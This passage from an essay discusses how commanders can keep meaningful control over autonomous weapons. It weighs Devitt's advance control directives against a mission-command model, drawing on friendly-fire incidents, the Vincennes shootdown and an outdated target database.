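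Leaving out the judgment isn't safe either. Patriot air-defence batteries have shot down friendly aircraft after misidentifying them as threats. Enemark suspects that their operators trusted the system because events moved too fast for them to do anything else. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship had little or no AI, and O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

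### Deciding in advance

If a crew has no time to weigh a decision during an attack, someone can weigh it beforehand, as navies do with the Goalkeeper gun. For example, a commander could order that a ship's guns may fire automatically only at objects flying faster than 600 metres a second. This would protect airliners, which cruise at about 250 metres a second, but it would also prevent the automatic mode from stopping slower cruise missiles. The commander has to decide whether to accept that risk, and she can do so after a night's sleep, without a stimulant.

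Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, calls this approach *meaningful human command*. She proposes that commanders write "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would first rehearse with the weapon in simulation. Engineers would slow down a fast system so that the commander could examine each of its decisions, and speed up a slow one, such as an undersea drone that does almost nothing for weeks. The commander would then work with experts to set out what the weapon may do and what it must never do. Devitt adds that commanders can't bear moral responsibility for a directive if their superiors gave them only part of the relevant information.

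Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that in medicine such documents often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover enough of the possibilities. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a small set of actions, and that the machine won't depart from what was agreed. That is reassuring in open water, but much less so on a road where a bus may turn up. A commander could bar the drones from firing whenever an unidentified vehicle stops within 100 metres of the target. But that rule would also protect a mortar crew parked beside an empty bus, and it would fail if the software didn't recognise the bus.

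Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, would give machines more freedom. They start from *mission command*, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and how much risk to accept, then let them work out the method. They argue that direct human control cancels the advantage of a fast machine and fails completely if the enemy jams the radio link. A machine that acts within its commander's intent could keep operating without the link.

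They admit that parts of this model fit machines badly. Mission command depends on mutual trust, and a drone can't trust its commander, even if she has confidence in it. It may also misread her intent, especially in complicated surroundings. A lieutenant ordered to stop the mortar fire understands that his colonel doesn't want him to kill a busload of people to do it. For a drone, somebody has to write that down, along with everything else the lieutenant would take for granted. Devitt's narrow list of permitted actions is therefore safer for now, although it gives up some of the flexibility that makes mission command attractive.

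Decisions made in advance can also go out of date. The school in Minab was listed in a database that analysts had years to correct, so a lack of time doesn't explain the listing. A commander who based a directive on such a record would have repeated the mistake, however carefully they considered it. Directives therefore need an expiry date, and the people who renew them need enough time to check the target again.
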